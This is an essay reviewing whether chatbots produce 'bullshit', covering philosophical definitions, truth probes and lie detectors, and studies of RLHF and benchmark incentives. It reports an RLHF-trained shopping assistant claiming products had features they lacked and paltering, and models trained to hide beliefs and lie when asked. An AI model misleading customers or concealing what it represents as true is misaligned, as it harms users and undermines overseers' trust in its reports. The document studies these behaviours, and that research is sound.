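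In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced a story in which Major fell in at a garden party in the summer of 1992, where foliage hid the edge of the water and photographers captured him climbing out smiling. When she entered the same prompt in November, the answer was that no such incident was on record. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had started checking its answers, but she adds in a footnote that it apparently had not, because other users still got false stories from similar prompts. The change could have been due to chance, since chatbots draw their words at random. The example illustrates the difference between bullshitting and not bullshitting, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

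Fisher describes several ways to stop a model from bullshitting. Software could compare a draft with reference texts before the user sees it, and remove or flag anything doubtful. A system could also recognise a factual question and pass it to another program. For example, ChatGPT could send a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, which calculates the answer from their coordinates. Or the system could retrieve a statement from an outside source. Fisher concludes that models can bullshit but don't have to, depending on how their developers build them.

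Her standard is deliberately low, and a system can meet it even if its sources are poor and its answer is false. A system that checked its claims and released only the false ones wouldn't be bullshitting either, though it would be doing something like lying.

The definition is clear when the check is a separate step, but most chatbots now mix checked and unchecked material. A system might find a web page about Major's time in office, summarise it accurately and add a date that isn't on the page. On Fisher's definition, the summary would not be bullshit but the date probably would. A reasoning model may also go over its answer in hidden text before replying. This is still next-token prediction, but it can catch errors, so it seems arbitrary to count only outside sources as checks. Fisher claims that, "as far as we know", ordinary text generation involves no assessment of truth. Researchers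 can test this by looking for such an assessment in a model's internal activity.

### Judging the answer alone

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) think we should look at what a model produces instead of asking about its attitude to truth. Wyatt sets out their three reasons. First, developers have trained some models for correctness, and these models appear to track the truth, so blaming their bad answers on complete indifference to it is misleading. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter suggests that the model could have cared about the truth, which is very much in dispute. Third, an account of bullshit should allow that models produce it on some occasions and not on others.

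Wyatt illustrates the third reason with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws in the argument that the author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but the Glasgow philosophers' view implies that the review is bullshit too.

Gunkel and Coghlan list faults such as falsity, exaggeration and pseudo-profundity, but Wyatt thinks they never developed a detailed account of bullshit. He offers one based on Cova's. A statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. A system is bullshitting if it is running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. On this account, the same model could bullshit in one setting and not in another. A model trained only on recent medical articles, and trained never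 to decline a question, is likely to invent a year if someone asks when Sally Hemings, a woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. A model trained on plenty of text about early American history could answer without inventing one.

The three accounts give different verdicts on the same answers:

| A chatbot's answer | Bullshit is text from a source indifferent to truth (Hicks, Humphries and Slater) | Bullshit is a factual answer that nothing has checked (Fisher) | Bullshit is a statement that doesn't help the inquiry (Wyatt) |
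|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no check | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Correct, after checking a reliable page | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| False, after checking an unreliable page | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |

Wyatt's account is the easiest to apply, because we can use it without knowing how the model works. But it loses the distinction between honest error and indifference to the truth, which made Frankfurt's idea useful. If a birdwatcher honestly mistakes a chimney for a heron, the report is bullshit on this account, because it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what was on the roof. And if ChatGPT had happened to guess the titles of five real articles, the list would not be bullshit, even though the next list would be no more reliable. Wyatt accepts that a better account of the process could also be selective, and Fisher's already is.

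In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) also study the text, using statistical analysis, and propose that chatbots play the "language game of bullshit". Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for a way of using words that belongs to a particular activity.

### Users, designers and hard bullshit

The Glasgow philosophers call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" and say that, if the model isn't a bullshitter, the person using it may be. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay doesn't care whether it is accurate, but wants the teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it. The student still cares a little about the content, because an essay on the wrong subject wouldn't fool anyone.

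They recognize that this explanation is incomplete. A person can also write bullshit with a pen, but that person chooses every word, whereas ChatGPT supplies the words itself. And unlike the student, a patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together cares a great deal about the truth, so the patient isn't responsible if the answer is bullshit.

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu had already blamed the designers in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). They argue that ChatGPT hadn't malfunctioned when it claimed that Mars has a population of 2.5 billion, because its designers built it to produce plausible replies and to guess when its data ran out. On their account, bullshit requires intent, but the intent can be the designers' instead of the machine's. An algorithm bullshits if its creators design it to impress or persuade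 people without taking care to make its output as true as possible.

Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a bullshitter disregards the truth, doesn't disclose this, and has an ulterior motive. For Gorrieri, the motive is OpenAI's interest in keeping people in the chat. The second requirement is the least clearly met, since Bergstrom and Ogbunu mention that AI websites were already displaying warnings about hallucinations in 2023. Gorrieri could answer that a general warning is easy to overlook when every reply sounds confident.

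Pantsar and Fabry object to any argument that shifts the charge of bullshit from the chatbot to its makers. They know of no evidence that OpenAI's developers meant to deceive anyone about ChatGPT's purpose, and they point out that the developers' attitudes are a separate matter from the chatbot's mistakes. The first point is a good reply to the charge of deliberate deception, but it is less effective against Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who accuse designers only of taking too little care. That charge can be true of some companies' models and not others, or truer of early models than of later ones.

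The case for hard bullshit attributes an intention to ChatGPT itself. The Glasgow philosophers argue that its function is to imitate human speech, and that this function is at least like an intention to pass as a normal partner in conversation. They also appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as people often do when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen. They say we will predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we treat it as wanting to tell the truth, and better if we treat it as wanting to seem like a person.

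Pantsar and Fabry reply that this confuses having an intention with being something we can usefully ascribe one to. Dennett saw much less difference between the two, so the reply will persuade only people who reject his view. The stance also predicts only some of what chatbots do. A system that wanted to seem like a person should avoid revealing that it is a machine, but the models that Xu and colleagues tested volunteered that they had no body. GPT-4 did write as if it had seen instruction manuals, as a system posing as a person would.

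### "Hallucination", "bullshit" or "mistake"

The dispute over the word "hallucination" concerns what it implies about a model's correct answers. The Glasgow philosophers give the example of Macbeth, who usually sees what is there but hallucinates a dagger. ChatGPT doesn't perceive anything, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. "Confabulation", which some writers prefer, has a similar fault, because it suggests that the model fills a gap only when its answer is false.

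"ChatGPT is bullshit" is right that the word "hallucination" makes errors sound like rare breakdowns in a system that normally perceives the world. But its claim that the same process produces true and false outputs holds only at the level of predicting tokens. When Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used an internal representation of Texas. It can't recall the facts of a court case that never existed, so it must produce an invented citation in some other way.

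"Bullshit" can make people think of chatbots as human, which is the Glasgow philosophers' own complaint about "hallucination". They worry that this can shift the blame for errors away from programmers and users. But a "bullshitter" is a kind of person, and in arguing for hard bullshit they credit ChatGPT with something like an intention to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry would rather drop all three words. They suspect that companies like "hallucination" because it disguises a weakness in the product, and they ask what we would lose by giving up such metaphors. If we spoke only of "mistakes", we would leave out correct answers that the model reached by a lucky guess.

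Whether we call false output "hallucination" or "bullshit" also affects how people try to fix it. The Glasgow philosophers warned that the word "hallucination" encourages developers to connect models to better sources, and they thought such attempts had failed. GeneGPT's success with genetics databases shows that this was too pessimistic. The early systems they cite did often misuse their tools, but that is a reason to improve the connection rather than abandon it.

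Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the word "bullshit" might discourage students from relying on an untrustworthy technology. Routledge argues that the word is counterproductive, and presents evidence that it undermines efforts to reduce the harm from AI, such as teaching students how AI works and how to question its answers. In a 2025 magazine article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, he calls for memorable terms for particular faults in place of a blanket moral judgement. Such terms would be more useful to students, who need to know that a chatbot may invent a reference even when its summary of a well-known theory is sound.

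Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that chatbots bullshit and asks whether people can still learn from them. He imagines a friend who always claims to have slept less than he really has. If the friend says three hours, you can work out that he slept for longer. If he is instead bullshitting and has no idea how long he slept, you learn nothing. But if someone bored in a gallery bluffs that the village behind Monet's haystacks depicts both stasis and change, you can look at the painting and judge the remark for yourself.

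Landes therefore advises people to use chatbots only for things they can check, such as whether a piece of code runs or a moral argument holds up. The lawyer could have followed this advice by looking up the cases before citing them. The advice is less useful to a patient who can't judge an answer about medicines. The patient needs to know how often the chatbot answers such questions correctly, and wouldn't learn that from being told that it hallucinates or bullshits.

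## Measuring whether a model's claims follow what it represents as true

Fisher thought that ordinary text generation lacked an assessment of truth. If researchers can find one in a model, they can test whether the model's claims follow it. A chatbot that makes a claim it rates as probably false is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter, or to a liar, than one that has no better information.

### A signal of truth

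Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave language models thousands of short statements, some true ("The city of Bhopal is in India") and some false ("Indium has the symbol As"). They recorded the models' activity at the full stop ending each statement and trained probes to separate the true statements from the false ones.

Earlier probes of this kind had an embarrassing fault. They sorted ordinary statements well but often failed on statements containing "not". Bürger and colleagues explained this with two patterns of activity:

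activity ≈ topic average + τ × G + τ × p × P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for one with "not". The pattern G always points from false to true, while P reverses when the statement contains "not". Suppose, to simplify, that the activity has only two numbers, with G affecting the first and P the second. Measured from the topic average, the four kinds of statement are then:

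| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| With "not" | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on ordinary statements can add the two numbers, which gives 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, but for statements with "not" the sum is always 0. A probe that uses only the first number gets all four cases right. By separating the two patterns, Bürger and colleagues classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies that models told in more realistic situations with 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already found that probes worked better on new material when they were trained on statements together with their opposites, and when the models were larger.

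*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why pretraining would produce such a signal, even though the loss depends on predicting the text whether or not it is true. True statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones. A page that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is more likely than an encyclopedia to contain further mistakes, so a model that detects the first mistake can predict the rest of the page better. A very small model trained on text with this property quickly memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true statements from false ones.

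### What a truth probe may be reading instead

Bürger later helped test whether his kind of probe detects truth or something correlated with it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.3 70B, the original kind of truth probe scored 0.63, and a version adapted to conversations scored 0.90.

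Both probes did badly when truth conflicted with an instruction. In one example, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared the correct answer in round brackets, (13), with a wrong answer in square ones, [11]. The original probe scored 0.07 on such pairs and the adapted one 0.11, so both nearly always scored the wrong answer higher when it followed the instruction. They seem to have measured whether an answer followed the instruction more than whether it was true. A new probe, trained on examples in which the two conflicted, scored a perfect 1 on this test, as its training would suggest. It also scored 0.98 on the characters, which were not in its training data. The researchers expect that other confusions of this kind remain to be found.

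Other research suggests that the signal is fragile. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on each altered set to rule out failures caused by training a probe only on normal text. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording grew less like the models' training text, even for questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with only two options, true and false, often confidently chose one for statements that were neither.

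What a model represents as true can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 a transcript in which a chatbot gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. The model at first represented "no" as the factual answer to questions such as whether it has subjective experiences, but by the end it represented "yes" as factual. Its representations of basic science hardly changed, and a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation. If so, a claim could follow what the model currently represents as true even though the same model would have represented it as false earlier in the conversation.

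The hardest test for a lie detector is a model trained to hide something. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute describe 13 such models. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it did not know the user's gender when asked. Detectors that read a model's internal activity or token probabilities were about 81% to 85% accurate on lies that researchers had prompted models to tell, but only 50% to 65% accurate on the trained models, where guessing would score 50%. Another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose hidden beliefs appeared there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

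There is good evidence that models distinguish true from false in short, plain statements, but much weaker evidence that they do so in long conversations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes carried over well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to other formats. Anyone who uses a probe to measure a chatbot's honesty has to check that it works in the setting where the chatbot makes its claims.

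### Confidence and familiar names

A model could also be sensitive to how likely it is to be right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. OpenAI found that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters A to D in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning (cited in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). These probabilities can differ greatly from the confidence the model expresses in words.

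Good calibration also doesn't establish that a model has stable beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), designed to separate honesty from accuracy, checks whether a model answers related questions consistently. Larger models did so more often, which makes it more reasonable to compare their claims with something like a belief.

Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps determine whether it answers a question. Features that favour declining are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude answered when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when they asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude usually claimed that Batkin plays chess.

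The mechanism can also fail without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although Claude couldn't recall any of his papers. The signal that affects whether Claude makes a claim therefore tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer will be true.

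### The Bullshit Index

In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues propose a way to measure how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. By "belief" they mean the probability that the model gives to a statement being true, and they count each claim as 1 if the model presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that the claims depend strongly on the beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them. For claims that can only be 1 or 0, the correlation is

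r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

where m₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, m₀ is the average for those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true".

Suppose a model's beliefs about six statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and it presents the first three as true and the rest as false. The two averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.311, and half of the claims are "true". So r is 0.6 / 0.311 × 0.5, or 0.965, and the index is 0.035. It isn't exactly 0 because the beliefs come in degrees and the claims don't. Here are some other patterns for the same six beliefs:

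| Claims, from the statement with belief 0.9 to the one with 0.1 | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, true, false, false, false | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| false, false, false, true, true, true | −0.965 | 0.035 |
| true, true, false, true, true, false | 0.227 | 0.773 |
| true, true, true, true, true, false | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| true, true, true, true, true, true | undefined | undefined |

The second row shows a consistent liar, who gets the same low score as an honest speaker but has a negative r. The low score fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to pay attention to the truth. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake also gets a low score, because the index compares claims with the model's beliefs and not with the facts.

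The formula gives no score for the speaker in the last row, who calls everything true, because there are no "false" claims to compare. Yet this is the clearest case of someone who makes claims regardless of what they believe. The index also leaves out the speaker's reasons for making a claim, which Stokke and Fallis's test depends on. In their examples, Jerry lies to spare Ben's feelings, and Louise will say anything to sell an umbrella. The two could hold the same beliefs and make the same claims, so they would get the same index, although only Louise is bullshitting.

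### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues used the index to study how RLHF affects an online shopping assistant. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer choosing between three products asks for a particular feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave. Only the assistant can see the products' details. In some scenarios those details showed that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it didn't, and in the rest they left the feature out. The researchers compared each of two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and had another language model classify the assistant's claims.

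The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

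Before RLHF, the microwave assistant told the customer that the cheapest model's information didn't mention a quick-start button. After RLHF, it claimed that all three microwaves had one and recommended the cheapest.

To measure belief, the researchers asked the model separately whether the product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". RLHF raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285, and positive claims increased especially sharply when the model gave "yes" a low probability. According to the project's web page, the model "becomes uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

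The facts still affected the assistant's claims after RLHF, but much less than before. Llama-3-8b claimed the feature 97.8% of the time when it was present and 67.9% of the time when it was absent, a gap of about 30 percentage points. Before RLHF, the gap was about 76 points.

### Paltering and other true-sounding talk

A salesperson can also mislead a customer without making a single false claim. This is called paltering, and it is one of four forms of bullshit that Liang and colleagues looked for in the assistant's answers:

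| Form | What it means | Example | Increase after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | An investment fund's strong past returns, with no mention of its high risks | 57.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements with no evidence | A drone service "enables significant reductions in delivery time" | 55.6% |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | A red car that combines "style, charm, and adventure" | 39.8% |
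| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | "Studies suggest" that a product "may help" in "some cases" | 26.8% |

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended a $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement" and praised its other features, without mentioning that the information didn't specify the filter type.

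After RLHF, paltering harmed customers' decisions more than any other form of bullshit. The researchers estimated how much each form reduced the value customers got from their purchases. For paltering, the reduction rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while for unverified claims it stayed about the same. The Bullshit Index can miss this kind of harm because every statement a palterer makes may match what the palterer believes.

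Weasel words are a less convincing sign of bullshit, because a speaker who doesn't know the answer can honestly say "may". When Liang and colleagues tested five models on political topics, weasel words were the most common of the four forms, but some of them may have been reasonable caution about disputed questions. Penalising every "may" would reward a model for hiding its uncertainty.

Asking models to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Telling an assistant to serve both the customer and a company with its own interests increased all four forms of bullshit.

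### Indifference or salesmanship?

The shopping experiment is good evidence that rewarding customers' immediate satisfaction can make a model's claims less dependent on the facts, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF in general. The raters rewarded answers before anyone found out whether the product was suitable, so training could reward overselling. The two models that Liang's team trained were also small and are now old. In related research, Liang and colleagues found that models misled people much less when training simulated what happened after the purchase before asking for a rating. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF reduced some kinds of false statement, including conspiracy theories.

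The rise in the index might partly reflect a bias towards "yes". In the earlier example with five "true" claims and one "false", the speaker could be following a strict rule of calling a statement true unless its probability is below 0.15. The claims would then depend entirely on the speaker's beliefs, yet the index is 0.425. A shop assistant who promises a feature unless almost certain that it's missing would get a similar score. This is bad for customers, but the assistant isn't ignoring their own beliefs. The model could still be indifferent to the truth as well as biased, since Frankfurt's advertiser shows that someone can be both a salesperson and a bullshitter. But we can't tell from a higher index alone whether the model's claims are less closely linked to its beliefs or it has a lower standard for saying "yes".

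The measure of belief is also weak. It relied on the probability of one token, and the question allowed only "yes" or "no", even when the assistant had no information about the feature. Haller and colleagues tested a similar measure, the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a statement is true. In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure deteriorated faster than the probes did as the wording became less familiar. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

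They also calculated the index for two larger models in separate sales and advice scenarios, and got 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These high figures deserve little weight. All the scenarios included bad news that the assistant should have disclosed, and if a model's beliefs hardly vary between scenarios, the correlation can be low even when its claims are honest. The figures are also inconsistent with the correlations published beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87.

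People didn't agree well on the four forms of bullshit either. The researchers showed answers to 1,200 people and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The language model that labelled the answers matched the majority's view 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of people agreed. The labels are therefore reasonable for blatant cases, but a small change in the number of weasel words means little.

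### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues made the 2025 argument that models invent answers because training and tests reward guessing. They trace the problem back to pretraining, and show that it would arise even if the training text contained no errors. They compare writing a true sentence with the easier task of recognising one. For a well-calibrated model and questions with many possible wrong answers, they prove that roughly

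rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling valid output from errors

A model can learn to recognise correct spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

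A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance when appropriate, but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the rest, and the second guesses and gets a tenth of them right:

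| Points lost for each wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | −80 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that guesses scores higher, despite getting 45 answers wrong. Developers who choose between models by this score will favour it. With a 1-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and a 9-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They call this an "open rubric" in a later version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

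This explanation of why a model might bluff doesn't assume that it wants to deceive anyone. But it doesn't explain every false claim. Many models miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" because they process tokens instead of letters, while a reasoning model that spelled the word out got it right. It also doesn't explain why the shopping assistant claimed that a product had a feature, since the assistant already had information showing that the product lacked it. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer.

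### False answers and abstentions in recent models

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple check in which a model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges that its answers disagree. The percentages below come from their published scores with and without a penalty for errors.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
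|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the most correct answers but almost never declined to answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the time. The check used only GPT-5 and cut its wrong answers by about two-thirds. GPT-5's answers therefore contained usable information about when it was likely to be wrong, but it normally answered anyway. The check also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason not to use it.

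Stating the penalty helped too. When the researchers told the models that they would lose a point for a wrong answer, GPT-5's average score under that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude also adjusted in the other direction, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when wrong answers carried no penalty and the instructions told it to guess. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were overconfident even when told the penalty.

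The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, the rates for three models released in 2026 were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If GPT-5.5 failed to answer 40 questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 34 of them. A model can know a great deal and still have a high rate, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly.

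Models can do much better when a question has no true answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 made-up species of microbe, with the option of answering "NA" if they didn't know a species. The models gave a false classification 33.6% of the time, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the invented names and Grok 4 rejected 96%, while a small Llama model rejected only 8%.

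GPT-5 and Grok 4 had given wrong answers to nearly half of the ordinary factual questions. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the microbe test explicitly offered a way to decline and that the names were entirely unfamiliar. If these models have a mechanism like Claude's, an invented microbe would not override their default of declining to answer, just as "Michael Batkin" did not override Claude's. A real species that appeared only once or twice in a model's training text would be a harder test, because the name might be familiar enough to prompt an answer even if the model had retained nothing else about the species.
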